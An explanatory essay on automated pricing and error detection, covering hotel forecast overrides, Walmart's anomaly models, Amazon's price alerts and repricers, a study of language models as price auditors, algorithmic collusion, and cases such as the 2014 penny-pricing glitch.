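Automated hotel pricing can now run without routine approval. Cloudbeds' software publishes its price recommendations directly once a hotel switches Autopilot on, and Prostay's does so for any strategy set to Auto-Apply. The availability of these settings does not show how many hotels use them or whether those hotels earn more.

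Cloudbeds advises hotels to first spend 7 to 14 days checking the recommendations by hand. This is long enough to find a badly chosen price floor, but too short to judge most of the prices. After two weeks, a hotel knows how full it was on at most 14 of the nights the software priced, and it can't yet know whether the price for a night six months away was right.

### When overrides improve a forecast

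Hotels that keep people involved need to know which human changes help. Koupriouchina (2019), in *Judgmental adjustments in revenue management*, examined how revenue managers' overrides affected the accuracy of occupancy forecasts. Most of the data covered nights between March 2014 and April 2017 at 1,752 hotels around the world.

Overrides made closer to the guests' arrival improved accuracy more than early ones. Overrides of group forecasts improved it more than overrides for guests who book individually, and larger overrides were associated with larger improvements. Leiden University's *Hotel room rates* (2019), an account of the thesis, adds that frequent adjustments were also more favourable for group bookings. The effect differed from hotel to hotel.

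The advantage for groups is plausible because a sales team may know that a wedding party is about to sign for 40 rooms before any booking reaches the system, whereas individual guests give no such warning.

These results compare some kinds of override with others, so an early override that does worse than a late one could still improve the forecast, or it could make it worse. An early override might also earn more than a late one despite being less accurate, because an override made two days before arrival can affect the price only of rooms still unsold.

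The thesis's two datasets aren't directly comparable, so dividing the 228,649 adjustments in one by the 20,081,973 forecast cases in the other, which gives 1.1%, doesn't show how often managers override forecasts. The forecast dataset contains forecasts made at different times before arrival, so the same night can appear repeatedly. The adjustment dataset covers only nights with at least one override, and a manager may have overridden the same night several times.

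The adjustment rate would be about ten times higher per hotel night than per forecast case. The period covers 1,111 nights, so 1,752 hotels would have about 1.95 million hotel nights if all of them supplied data throughout. That works out to about ten forecast cases per hotel night and 11.7 adjustments per 100 hotel nights. Some nights had more than one override, so calculating the share of nights with an override would require the number of distinct nights in each dataset.

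Whether an override helped can also depend on how the hotel measures accuracy. In a separate study of one five-star hotel in the Netherlands, Koupriouchina compared the system's forecasts and the revenue manager's forecasts with actual occupancy in 2,043 cases. The 17 accuracy measures she used gave contradictory answers. An invented example with two nights shows how this can happen:

| | Quiet night | Busy night | Average error in rooms | Average error in percent |
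|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rooms actually occupied | 20 | 200 | | |
| System's forecast | 25 | 180 | 12.5 | 17.5% |
| Manager's forecast | 30 | 190 | 10 | 27.5% |

The manager's forecast has the smaller error when measured in rooms but the larger error when measured in percent. A hotel that cares mainly about busy nights should probably prefer the manager's forecast, but the overrides would count as a failure in a report that used percentages.

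Overrides can also depend on factors unrelated to demand. Schwartz and Cohen (2004), in *Hotel revenue-management forecasting*, gave 57 experienced revenue managers the same forecasts on four different computer interfaces. Those whose computer was slow and showed no chart made the fewest adjustments, about half as many as a group with a fast computer.

*Enhancing Revenue Management System Performance through Human-Algorithm Interaction*, from HSMAI, a hotel sales and marketing association, notes that the industry still largely lacks an objective measure of how often overrides succeed. Airline analysts have the same difficulty. Leiden University reports that the thesis recommends that managers log the reason for each override, especially large and frequent ones. A hotel could then find out, for example, that its overrides usually help for conferences but not for bad weather.

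### Marriott's advice on overrides

Marriott tells its hotels to override the system less often. *One Yield version 2 Update* (2018), written for the companies that manage Marriott's franchised hotels, says that frequent overrides make the demand forecast less accurate. It advises managers to override only when they have specific information, such as a new special event, "or within reason". A dashboard shows the management companies how often their hotels override the system. A year later, Marriott added a checklist-style tool for the hotels themselves. *One Yield System Self Audit Tool* (2019) says it can detect trends in overrides.

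The update doesn't explain how overrides damage a forecast, but they could do so by making demand look weaker than it is. Suppose a manager raises the Saturday rate from £180 to £220, and the hotel sells 60 rooms instead of 80. If the system doesn't allow fully for the higher price, it will underestimate Saturday demand and recommend a lower price next time, which the manager then has to override again.

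Marriott wants managers to correct the system's inputs instead of its output. It tells them to keep the next year's daily forecast of group bookings up to date, including groups that haven't booked yet. A manager who expects a 40-room wedding should enter the 40 rooms and let the system work out the price. This fits Koupriouchina's finding that overrides of group forecasts were the more useful kind.

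Marriott also says that hotels' results improve significantly when they adopt the recommendations of One Yield, its own system. Marriott has an interest in saying so, and well-run hotels may be better at both following recommendations and making money. Marriott may not be able to make its franchised hotels follow the recommendations. According to FDD Ninja, a website that summarises franchise documents, the 2025 document for Marriott's Delta brand requires hotels to use One Yield but leaves the final decision on prices to the franchisee.

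The advice to override sparingly works only while the forecast is basically sound. Marriott's *Enhanced One Yield Transient Demand Forecast* (2020) explains that the old forecast for individual guests was "designed for market stability" and was built on the assumption that slight disruptions would repeat. In late November 2020, Marriott began replacing it with one that relied more on recent bookings and included assumptions about recovery from the pandemic.

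Until then, a manager who corrected every night would have appeared on the dashboard to be overriding too often, even if every correction was justified. A high override rate at one hotel may mean its manager needs training, but a jump at hundreds of hotels in the same month is more likely to come from the forecast.

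## Online retail: reviewing products

Nobody at a large online retailer knows every product the way a hotel manager can get to know every night on the calendar. Walmart's site had tens of millions of products in 2019, and a category specialist who opened an alert might never have heard of the item. Alerts therefore had to include a possible problem as well as the product to look at.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' description of Walmart's system is still the most detailed published account of how a large retailer checks its own prices, but it is dated. By 2023, Sarpal and colleagues, who also worked at Walmart, were calling the system's models "legacy models".

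### What the models looked at

Walmart's system handled about 100,000 changes in suppliers' costs a day, as well as the million price changes. Its larger models used up to 121 figures for each product. Seventeen were prices of some kind, including the cost, the price in Walmart's stores and competitors' prices. The others included the average past price, the change since yesterday, the number in stock and whether the item was in a promotion. The models also used the number of units in a pack, which could help them detect that a supplier had sent the cost of two cartridges instead of one.

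The simplest model, Gaussian naive Bayes, used only six main figures. It divided the price and four others by the cost, took logarithms, and compared the five results with what was normal for the product's department:

score = sum of (x − μ)² / σ²

Here x is one of the five log ratios, and μ and σ are its average and standard deviation in that department. The score is the sum of five squared z-scores, and the model flags a product if the total exceeds a threshold. The model treats the five ratios as independent, although they all contain the cost. If a supplier really doubles its price, all five ratios change at once, and the model counts the same event five times.

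The shared cost does help explain a flag, however. When the supplier sent the pack cost of $56 and the software priced a single cartridge at $80, the price was still the usual 1.43 times the cost. But a competitor's price of $40 was only 0.71 times the cost, and so was the average past price. When several ratios look odd, Walmart's system marks the cost as suspect because those ratios all include it. The system then adds any figure whose ratio to that cost looks normal, which here is the $80 price. The reviewer would correctly see "cost" and "price" as the suspects.

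The system used the same method to explain every flag, including those from its more accurate random forest model. A reviewer could therefore get an explanation that had little to do with why the random forest had flagged the product.

### Five models on one test

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared five models on 1,068,000 products, of which 1,068 had known errors. Three of them, naive Bayes, an isolation forest and an autoencoder, learned only what normal products looked like. An isolation forest flags products that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a product's figures and flags those it can't reconstruct well. The other two, a random forest and gradient boosting, learned from examples of errors, and both combine many decision trees. A random forest trains its trees separately, while gradient boosting trains each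 new tree to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones.

| Model | Learned from known errors? | Precision | Recall | Time for one price |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaussian naive Bayes | No | 29% | 23% | 0.09 ms |
| Autoencoder | No | 66% | 55% | 0.93 ms |
| Isolation forest | No | 76% | 58% | 30 ms |
| Gradient boosting | Yes | 93% | 96% | 0.17 ms |
| Random forest | Yes | 94% | 94% | 216 ms |

Walmart launched with naive Bayes, the worst of the five models, because it had few examples of errors at first. Reviewers' verdicts gradually supplied more, and Walmart then added the random forest to the daily check of the whole catalogue. It also kept naive Bayes, partly because a model trained on known errors may not recognise a new kind.

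### Why the hold used the weakest model

The real-time hold continued to use naive Bayes alone because Walmart needed an answer well within a millisecond, and the random forest was too slow for prices arriving one at a time. In batches of 1,000, the random forest took only 0.32 milliseconds per product, but prices would have had to wait for a batch to fill.

Walmart passed over gradient boosting for the hold, although it caught four times as many errors in the test as naive Bayes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call speed "one primary reason" for the choice, but gradient boosting took 0.17 milliseconds, so speed doesn't explain it. They also say they were still exploring better models. The number of inputs may have been another reason, because gradient boosting needed 121 figures at the moment a price changed, and collecting them could take longer than the calculation.

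Walmart held only the prices that ranked highest for possible loss, so most errors were left for the daily check, and alerts then usually took a week or two to resolve. At 150 sales a day, a retailer with 500 cartridges mistakenly priced at $4 would sell out in less than four days and lose $12,000. The daily check could help the retailer find the cause of such an error but would probably not stop the stock from selling out.

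### Why the test was easier than the job

Walmart divided 2,137 known errors between training and testing. Staff had noticed about two-thirds of them by chance over the years and recorded them. The others came from the past year's reviews of products that the system had flagged. Neither source could include errors that staff had overlooked and the system had not flagged, so the random forest's 94% recall applies to the kinds of error that Walmart already knew how to find.

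Ramakrishnan and colleagues also divided the known errors at random. If one faulty supplier file had produced 40 of them, about 20 would have gone into the training data and about 20 into the test data. Recognising those test errors would be much easier than recognising the next supplier's mistake.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also made the test easier by removing products with extreme values from the supposedly normal set. A correct price can be extreme, as the $20 clearance price was, so removing these products gave the models fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

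A small increase in the false alarm rate can greatly reduce precision. The random forest's results imply about 64 false alarms among the 1,066,932 normal products. If a live catalogue contained enough odd but correct prices to produce ten times as many false alarms, the rate would still be only one per 1,700 products, but precision would fall from 94% to 61%.

### Two months of alerts

The daily check produced 5,205 alerts in two months, or about 87 a day, which is less than one for every 100,000 products. Even so, staff resolved only 1,625, or about 27 a day. At that rate, the other 3,580 would have taken more than four months to resolve.

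Staff marked 756 of the resolved alerts as false alarms, so precision was 53.5%. (Ramakrishnan and colleagues once give the number as 836, but only 756 matches the precision they report.) Ramakrishnan and colleagues had hoped for at least 80%, so they rechecked a random sample of 100 of the 756. About 49 were real errors by the designers' definition. If the same share applied to all 756, only 386 were false alarms and precision was 76.2%.

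| | Resolved alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff's verdicts | 1,625 | 756 | 53.5% |
| Adjusted after the second look | 1,625 | 386 | 76.2% |

The adjusted figure is uncertain. With a sample of 100, the true share of wrongly rejected alerts could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, which would put precision between 72% and 81%. The second look also covered only alerts that staff had rejected. If staff wrongly confirmed some of the other 869, precision would be lower.

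The 3,580 unresolved alerts matter more, because the precision of the whole list by the staff's verdicts could be anywhere from 17%, if all of them were false alarms, to 85%, if all were real. Neither extreme is likely, but specialists may well have dealt with the obvious cases first, so the resolved alerts may not be representative of the rest.

The production system accepted flags from either model, used different thresholds and sent only the highest-ranked cases for review, so the fall from 94% in the test to 53.5% in production does not measure how much the random forest deteriorated.

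### When the price is right and the alert is too

Most of the disagreement was about errors in competitors' prices, which only the designers counted as errors. Suppose the cartridge's $28 cost and $40 price are correct, but Walmart's data list a competitor's price as $4,000. If the system flags the cartridge, the specialist marks it as a false alarm, but the designers count it as a success.

I think both were right, because they had different jobs. A specialist responsible for selling cartridges has little reason to spend time on a competitor's listing. A firm could avoid the argument by recording two verdicts for each alert, one on the price and one on the data.

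The ranking formula probably sent specialists many such cases, because it uses the largest gap between the price and the product's other main figures. For 500 cartridges, the mistaken $4,000 produces a possible loss of $1.98 million, even though every cartridge is on sale at the right price. A large error in the reference data can therefore put a product near the top of the queue.

Staff's verdicts also went back into the models as training data. If the designers hadn't checked these verdicts, the random forest would gradually have learned that incorrect competitor prices were normal, and precision as measured by staff would have improved. Ramakrishnan and colleagues planned to have several people review some alerts. Four years later, Sarpal and colleagues wrote that human labels tend to be less reliable for prices than for images or text, and they created most of their training labels with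 rules instead.

### Checking other sellers' prices

Sarpal and colleagues' system covers products that independent sellers offer on Walmart's site. They could not reuse the 2019 models unchanged, because they lacked reliable figures for the sellers' costs and stock, and sellers sometimes put products in the wrong category. There were also far more updates to process, about 100 million a day to prices or the reference prices behind them.

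Their system looks only for prices that are too high. Each time a figure changes, it works in four steps:

1. Three small models check for faulty reference prices and discard any they find.
2. Another model estimates which of the remaining reference prices are most reliable for that kind of product.
3. The system takes a weighted average of them as its estimate of a reasonable price.
4. It multiplies the estimate by a fixed factor, which gives the ceiling, and removes any offer above it.

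If the estimate is $40 and the factor is 2, the limit is $80, so an $85 cartridge disappears from the site. Walmart doesn't publish the real factor. On products with at least one suspicious reference price, the new system caught 72% of excessive prices, while the old rules caught 51%. Its precision was also slightly higher, at 86%. Sarpal and colleagues judged what was reasonable by the average price customers had recently paid. That figure was missing for more than 90% of the catalogue, so the results may not hold for products that rarely sell.

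People get involved only after the software has removed an offer. Walmart notifies the seller, who can lower the price or dispute the removal. If someone at Walmart then finds the price reasonable, they raise the ceiling by hand, and every offer below the new ceiling returns to the site.

Disputes are a useful source of exceptions because sellers know their products and have a reason to complain. But a seller with a correct price of $85 may find it easier to charge $79 than to dispute the removal. The offer then goes back on sale without anyone examining it, and the removal looks like a success.

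Walmart also had staff review up to 50 removed offers a day, chosen to cover a wide variety of products. This could reveal false alarms that sellers hadn't disputed, but not excessive prices that stayed on the site.

### A small seller's floor and ceiling

A small seller usually has no anomaly models or review team, and relies on a price floor and ceiling. Amazon's repricer requires a floor, but the ceiling is optional. According to Amazon's *What is Automate Pricing?*, if the seller sets no ceiling, the repricer keeps the price from rising significantly above recent prices. If the seller does set one, the repricer also compares offers with Amazon's own limits on high prices. The seller has to work out the lowest safe price without similar help.

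An Amazon moderator on the company's forum told Seller_BjZALyPnGOMLT to calculate the floor by adding the cost of the item, Amazon's fees and the minimum profit the seller wants. If the fee is a percentage of the price, the seller can find the floor by dividing the cost plus the profit by the share of the price left after the fee. A seller who pays $31 to buy and ship a cartridge, wants a profit of $1 and pays a 15% fee needs a floor of $37.65, because $32 is 85% of that.

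The floor is correct only if the cost used to calculate it is correct. If the supplier adds $3 and nobody updates the floor, the repricer can follow a competitor down to $37.65 and lose $2 on every sale. This triggers no alert because the price is still at the limit the seller chose. A seller with 12,000 products would need to recalculate the floors automatically whenever costs change, so a wrong cost would produce both a wrong floor and a wrong price.

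Sellers who use another company's repricer may have two sets of limits, one in the repricer and one in their Amazon account. *Potential pricing errors*, a help page from Repricer.com, describes the limits in the Amazon account as a safety net. If the repricer sends a price outside them, Amazon deactivates the listing at once, and the seller has to correct the price. Aura, another repricer, advises sellers not to store limits in the Amazon account. Its software can't read those limits, so it may send a price that the seller has allowed in Aura but not at Amazon. If the floor were $36 in Aura and $38 at Amazon, Amazon would deactivate the cartridge's listing at a price of $37.

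Aura's advice prevents some false alarms, but it also removes the only floor that is independent of the repricer. That matters when the repricer fails, as RepricerExpress did in 2014 when it cut many sellers' prices to a penny. It would be safer to keep both sets of limits and make Amazon's slightly wider. With a floor of $35 at Amazon, the repricer could use its whole range, and a price of one cent would still deactivate the listing.

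### Amazon's alerts

Amazon also tests sellers' prices against its own standards. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), describes how it does this. Algorithms and statistical models use current and past offers on Amazon, along with prices at other retailers, to calculate price caps that change over time. Amazon then sorts the offers that exceed them into three categories:

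| Category | What happens to the offer |
|---|---|
| Pricing error | Amazon removes it from the site |
| Significantly high price | It can't become the Featured Offer, and appears less prominently in search results |
| Uncompetitive price | The same |

Amazon may also exclude offers in the last two categories from advertising. An "uncompetitive" price can be intentional, so these alerts cover much more than mistakes. According to the Bundeskartellamt's preliminary assessment, many sellers can't cover their costs under the caps. An alert that another shop sells a cartridge for $30 doesn't help a seller who pays $31 to buy and ship it.

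Amazon warns sellers of potential pricing errors and deactivates the listing in more serious cases, according to its notice for sellers. Sellers can then find the listing on the Pricing Health page, reconsider the price and reactivate the offer. Amazon's guide for developers lists reference prices that an alert may include, such as the average selling price over 60 days, the highest price Amazon itself charged in the past 14 days, and a price based on competitors outside Amazon.

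The replies to the notice are mostly complaints. One seller received a "Potential High Pricing Error" alert for a Pokémon card priced at $1 with free shipping, and Amazon's support staff advised lowering the price. Another waited six days for Amazon to restore listings priced no higher than Amazon's own. Several objected that they had no reference price to compare with or no way to appeal. The replies show that a seller can have trouble finding out why a price failed, but not how often Amazon is wrong, because sellers who are satisfied with an alert seldom post about it.

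Suspected low prices can also make listings inactive. In *Fix Potential Low Price Error, But Price Isn't Low*, a seller who had just activated over 12,000 listings reported that thousands were inactive for this reason, even though the prices were within the seller's own limits. Amazon's moderator suggested finding the cause for one or two products first. This is good advice when so many flags appear at once, because they probably share a cause.

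A seller in Britain had the opposite experience, described in another forum post, *Bots Exploit 1-Minute Pricing Error*. The seller cut the price of a £599 product to £10 to see how the fees would change, intending to leave it there for a minute. Customers bought 30 units, and 18 had shipped before anyone cancelled the orders. One commenter pointed out that Amazon can take over an hour to update a price. Another seller replied that their own misplaced decimal points usually made prices too high, such as £599 instead of £5.99, and that Amazon had suspended those listings immediately. Two anecdotes prove little, but they give sellers a good reason to set a price floor instead of relying on Amazon to notice a low price.

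### Answering an alert with another rule

An alert doesn't necessarily reach a person. Amazon's guide explains how a seller's software can receive a Pricing Health alert, read the competitive price in it and apply a rule that matches or undercuts that price. Walmart's *Manage your pricing strategy* similarly recommends turning on a competitive repricing rule to reduce the risk of Walmart removing a listing.

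This saves work if the reference price is right. But a seller might offer a pack of two cartridges for $76 while Amazon compares it with a single cartridge sold elsewhere for $40. When the alert flags the pack as too expensive, the rule clears the alert by cutting the price to $40, even though the pack cost the seller $56. A person would probably have noticed the mismatch, but when software handles alerts this way, only the price floor can prevent the cut.

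Regulators have begun to limit Amazon's price controls for a different reason: Amazon competes with the sellers whose prices it judges. In February 2026, the Bundeskartellamt prohibited the controls in Germany, except against excessive prices, according to Jones Day's *German Competition Authority Fines Amazon for Allegedly Influencing Prices of Third-Party Sellers* (2026). Germany's Federal Court of Justice will hear the case on 26 January 2027, according to Schebitz's *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon* (2026). Amazon has also relaxed its pricing rule for sellers in Japan after a review by Japan's competition authority, according to Seyfferth's *Amazon Japan lockert die Preisregel für Verkäufer* (2026).

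### Language models as price auditors

Large retailers publish little about how they currently check prices. *A Modular LLM Framework for Explainable Price Outlier Detection*, a paper by Amazon researchers, provides some indirect evidence. It mentions internal systems that flag high prices and professional auditors who overrule some of the flags. The researchers want a language model to do part of the auditors' work, but they describe their system as an initial exploration, so the paper isn't evidence that Amazon uses a language model this way.

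The main attraction is the low cost. The researchers assume that an auditor paid $10 an hour checks three products in that time, or $3.33 per product. Their system, which used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost about 10.5 cents per product. That is still too expensive to use on every price. A retailer with a million price changes a day would pay about $105,000 a day, and reviewing 400 million products once would cost $42 million.

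A retailer could instead use the language model to check prices that a cheaper test had already flagged. The researchers tried something close to this with 185 products that Amazon's systems had flagged as too expensive and auditors had cleared. The language model agreed with the auditors on 76% of them, but because the auditors had cleared every product, a system that never flagged anything would have scored 100%. When the researchers required a larger price difference before counting a comparison as evidence, agreement rose to 95%, but the system then caught none of the overpriced products in a separate test.

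In the earlier example, a test produced 10,890 flags, of which 900 were real errors. If all the flags concerned high prices and the language model performed as it did in the researchers' tests, it would cut the list to about 2,700 for roughly $1,150. Precision would rise from 8% to 13%, but the model would keep only 342 of the real errors and discard 558. It would be more useful for deciding which flags people should see first than for dismissing flags.

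The researchers also ran their system on 5,400 popular products without known answers, and it flagged 7.8%. They wanted to flag fewer than 10% so that reviewers would not have too much to check. The 7.8% is the share of products flagged and doesn't show how many flags were wrong, although the paper's introduction calls it a false-discovery rate. In a version that let the language model choose how large a price difference should count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 10.4% of the products, and the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, with the same instructions, flagged 24.2%. On the 40 products with known answers, Claude 4 Sonnet caught the same share of overpriced products as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but raised more false alarms.

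Both models were out of date by late 2026, and a current model might do much better. But a retailer that switched from one to the other without adjusting its threshold would have more than doubled its reviewers' work.

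## Wrong prices that pass unflagged

Tests that examine one price at a time can miss errors that build up slowly or cost only a few cents per product. They also miss errors in the data they rely on, and prices that follow the firm's rules but still do harm. Even if a test catches an error, a seller can lose much of its stock before anyone responds if the software fails fast enough.

### Slow drift

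Suppose a retailer flags any price that changes by more than 5% in a day, and its software cuts the price of the $40 water filter cartridge by 3% every day. After 30 days the price is $40 × 0.97³⁰, or $16.04, which is 60% lower than it started and about $12 below cost. The price goes unflagged because no daily cut has exceeded 5% and it is still above the $15 floor.

A wrong price can pass unflagged even when the software has no fault. If two repricers each undercut the other by 1.5% once a day, both prices fall by about 3% a day until one repricer reaches its floor.

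Whether a test catches the drift depends on how far back it looks. On day 30, the same $16.04 gives very different results:

| Compared with | Reference price | Fall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yesterday's price | $16.54 | 3% |
| Average of the previous 7 days | $18.15 | 12% |
| Average of the previous 30 days | $26.62 | 40% |
| Price 30 days ago | $40.00 | 60% |

The weekly average falls along with the price, so the gap never grows beyond 12%. If the retailer flagged prices more than 20% away from the 30-day average, it would catch the cartridge on day nine, at $30.41, while the price still covered the $28 cost. But this test adjusts slowly to deliberate changes, and would keep flagging the cartridge for 13 days after a planned, permanent 30% price cut.

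Comparing the price with the cost would also catch the drift, on day 12. That test is less useful to hotels and airlines, because one more guest or passenger costs them little, so the price can fall a long way before it drops below that cost.

### Fifty cents at a time

Suppose the software leaves a 50-cent packaging charge out of the prices of 20,000 products, and the retailer sells three of each product a day. The retailer loses $30,000 a day (20,000 × $0.50 × 3), or almost $11 million a year.

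Each product loses only $1.50 a day, half the cost of a $3 review. In a ranking by possible loss, the error would score $100 if 200 were in stock, compared with $18,000 for the cartridge mistakenly priced at $4. Most of these products wouldn't be ranked at all, because a cartridge at $39.50 instead of $40 has a robust z-score of about −0.1, and the threshold in the earlier example was 4.

The cost rule undervalues a review here because it treats each price separately. A reviewer who traced one of the errors to the missing charge could correct all 20,000 prices and save $30,000 a day. Even checking every product individually would cost $60,000, or two days' losses, but the retailer would first need a reason to do either review.

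Totals can reveal such errors. If the 20,000 products make up a department that normally earns $5 on each sale, its daily profit falls from $300,000 to $270,000. A manager who gets a regular summary, as Taylor recommended, would probably notice a 10% fall. If the same products are scattered across a catalogue that earns $10 million a day, the $30,000 fall is only 0.3%, and ordinary variation will hide it.

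### When the reference is wrong

A test can't catch a wrong price if it compares the price with a figure that contains the same error. Sellers on Amazon's British site described a case like this in *Amazon price bug my fba items selling for 70% cheaper*, a forum thread started by Seller_0KUBbLWjYxgEf. They used Fulfilment by Amazon, which stores sellers' goods and ships the orders. Amazon's data suddenly showed a £4.49 delivery charge on some of their products, although delivery was still free for customers.

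The repricers subtracted the £4.49 to keep the total price competitive, so a product that should have cost £9.99 went on sale at £5.50. They still calculated the total as £9.99, but the customer paid only £5.50. One seller responded by adding £4.49 to every price floor, which suggests that the software was also checking the floor against the false total.

The same deduction has very different effects on cheap and expensive products:

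| Intended price | Price after the deduction | Cut |
|---:|---:|---:|
| £5.49 | £1.00 | 82% |
| £9.99 | £5.50 | 45% |
| £24.99 | £20.50 | 18% |
| £59.99 | £55.50 | 7% |

A test that flags any price below a third of the previous price would catch only the first. A seller in another thread, *Possible Pricing Error*, reported selling hundreds of lines at 50p to £1. Errors on expensive products were probably harder to notice, although the loss per sale was the same.

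Customers of at least three repricing companies reported the fault. One customer wrote in Seller_WBZqB97UO8Unv's thread, *Fba items having postage charges added to price*, that they had sold hundreds of items in about an hour. Because the companies' software made the same mistake on the same day, the likely cause is the data they share. That supports the sellers' view that Amazon was at fault, though it isn't confirmation from Amazon.

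A similar error may have occurred earlier. A reader of ChannelX (2019), a news site for online sellers, complained that for weeks, incorrect prices in Amazon's data had caused repricing software to cut the prices of random items by £5.99, then correct them 20 minutes later. A daily check could easily miss an error that lasts 20 minutes.

Amazon's price alerts may have a similar fault. In the forum post *Critical Pricing Glitch*, a British seller complains that Amazon compares its sellers' prices with those at shops such as Tesco and Boots but ignores what the shops charge for delivery. If the seller is right, Amazon can flag an item at £6 with free delivery as overpriced because a shop sells it for £4 plus £3.95 for delivery. As with the two-cartridge pack, a seller who cuts the price to clear the alert then charges too little.

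Exchange rates cause the same problem for airlines. After a currency conversion error at the Japanese airline ANA in 2023, one customer bought a return business-class ticket from Jakarta to Honolulu for 13 million Vietnamese dong, or about $550. Fortune (2023) reports that the fare later rose to $8,200. If every fare on a website uses the same wrong exchange rate, comparing the fares with each other won't reveal the error. To find it, the airline has to convert them back with an exchange rate from another source.

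### Two repricers in a loop

In 2011, a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a developmental biology textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he checked the page every day until the pattern became clear.

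Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

That is an increase of almost 27% a day. Two repricers that follow each other will raise prices without limit if the product of their multipliers is above 1, and lower them towards zero if it is below 1, unless a ceiling or floor stops them.

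A reviewer at either company could have read that company's rule and found nothing obviously wrong. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only competitor for a new copy. Eisen's preferred explanation for the other rule is that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so its price had to be higher to cover the purchase.

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97. The loop's starting price is unknown, but from $134.97 it would have taken about 51 days to reach the peak, and a ceiling of $1,000 would have stopped it on the ninth day. A 5% daily limit would have flagged the first increase, while a test for prices that had more than tripled since the day before would have flagged none. Comparing either new copy's price with those of the used copies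 would have revealed the error, but comparing the two new copies with each other would not.

Eisen concludes that somebody eventually noticed, but it is unknown whether a test flagged the price or someone saw the page. The loop probably did little damage, because nobody was likely to buy the book at that price. A loop that stopped at twice the normal price would have attracted less attention and might have cost the sellers more.

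Competitors can exploit such rules. A reader of ChannelX (2014) recalls hearing a seller with about 1,000 products explain on a radio programme how he lowered his prices so that other sellers' repricers would follow. Once they had sold out at a low margin, he raised his prices again. The other sellers' data were accurate, so a test for faulty reference prices would not have flagged the price cuts.

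### High prices that look normal

Pricing algorithms can also settle at a high price and stay there. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, studied this in a simulated market with two firms, no costs and whole-number prices from 0 to 5. In each round, 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm, or split equally between the two if their prices matched, but none would pay more than 4.

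If both firms charge 4, each sells to 30 customers and earns 120. A firm that cuts its price to 3 sells to all 60 and earns 180. The researchers used an algorithm that had learned its strategy in simulated play against other algorithms. It charged 4 as long as the other firm did. If the other firm undercut it, the algorithm charged 1 in the next round. If both firms then charged 1, it returned to 4.

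This makes undercutting unprofitable. A firm that cuts to 3 earns 180 in the first round, but only 30 in the second, when both firms charge 1. The total of 210 is less than the 240 it would have earned by staying at 4. Two copies of the algorithm can therefore keep prices at the highest level customers will accept, even if the firms have no agreement.

An exception test would have trouble finding this high price, because each firm's price equals its own past prices and its competitor's, and sales match the forecast. The test would probably flag only the drop from 4 to 1, which exceeds the one-third limit. That drop is part of the brief price war that helps to keep prices high.

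The high price costs customers money but increases the firm's profit, so customers would count it as a miss, while a firm that tests only for its own losses has no reason to flag it.

The risk may be smaller when people can decide whether to use the algorithm. Normann and colleagues had 300 participants play five games of many rounds each. A third always set their own prices. Of the others, one group could let the algorithm set their prices, and the other could get recommendations they could override. In the last game, prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it. Participants often undercut the algorithm or overrode its recommendations, which made it less attractive to use.

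But these participants saw the price in every round. A reviewer who opens only flagged cases would seldom have reason to question a price that stays at 4. Normann and colleagues also cite field studies in fuel retailing, online retail and rental housing in which algorithmic pricing raised prices or supported coordination, so the laboratory result does not rule out the problem in real markets.

### Surge prices in an emergency

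A price can follow the firm's rules and still be unacceptable to the public. On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people tried to leave the area, demand for Uber rose and its software raised fares to as much as four times the usual level. Some passengers faced a minimum fare of A$100.

The software was working as intended, since higher fares reduce demand and attract drivers. Uber first defended the increase publicly for that reason. After widespread criticism, it offered free rides out of the city centre and refunded passengers who had paid the higher fares. It kept paying drivers more to attract them, without charging people who were trying to get away. Uber later apologised for not stopping surge pricing immediately.

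Better thresholds might not have helped. A test for large changes could easily have flagged a fourfold increase, but Uber's first response suggests a reviewer might have approved it. Staff knew fares had risen and thought there was a good reason. Whether Uber's systems also flagged the increase is not public.

A firm can decide in advance how to limit prices in an emergency. In July 2014, Uber agreed with New York's attorney general to cap surge pricing there during emergencies, based on fares from the previous 60 days, excluding the highest ones. In September 2017, as Hurricane Irma approached Florida, JetBlue capped fares on its direct flights out of the state at $99. Both limits depend on someone recognising an emergency, which booking data alone may not reveal.

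### One hour at a penny

RepricerExpress, a company in Northern Ireland, sold repricing software to Amazon sellers. It advertised the service as "risk free and safe in every way", according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). At about 7pm on Friday 12 December 2014, the software began sending Amazon wrong prices, many as low as 1p.

The fault lasted about an hour, but some products may have stayed on sale at 1p for much longer. RepricerExpress had fixed the problem for new prices by about 8pm. Correcting the wrong prices already on Amazon's site took several more hours. The company told customers at 9.33pm that it was still looking for the cause, and at 11.08pm that it was restoring the original prices. Early on Saturday, it announced that this was largely complete.

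Estimates of the scale range from thousands of products, in Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014), to up to 75 million items from more than 2,000 sellers, in Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company*. The larger figure would average about 37,000 items per seller. It may include everything the sellers had listed, since one seller told ChannelX that only part of their stock was affected.

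The clearest account of a loss comes from Go2Games, a small video games retailer. Its staff were at the company's Christmas party and didn't immediately notice the problem. If every order had gone through, Go2Games would have lost more than £350,000 and received £262. Amazon cancelled most of the orders, but its warehouses automatically shipped 220 over the weekend. Customers had paid £146.59 for these goods, which were worth £10,990.78. The cancellations therefore prevented about 97% of the possible loss.

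Other sellers reported larger losses. One merchant quoted in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* said they had lost stock worth £100,000 within two hours and would be bankrupt in January. Sellers gave these figures in the first few days, before they could know how many orders Amazon would cancel.

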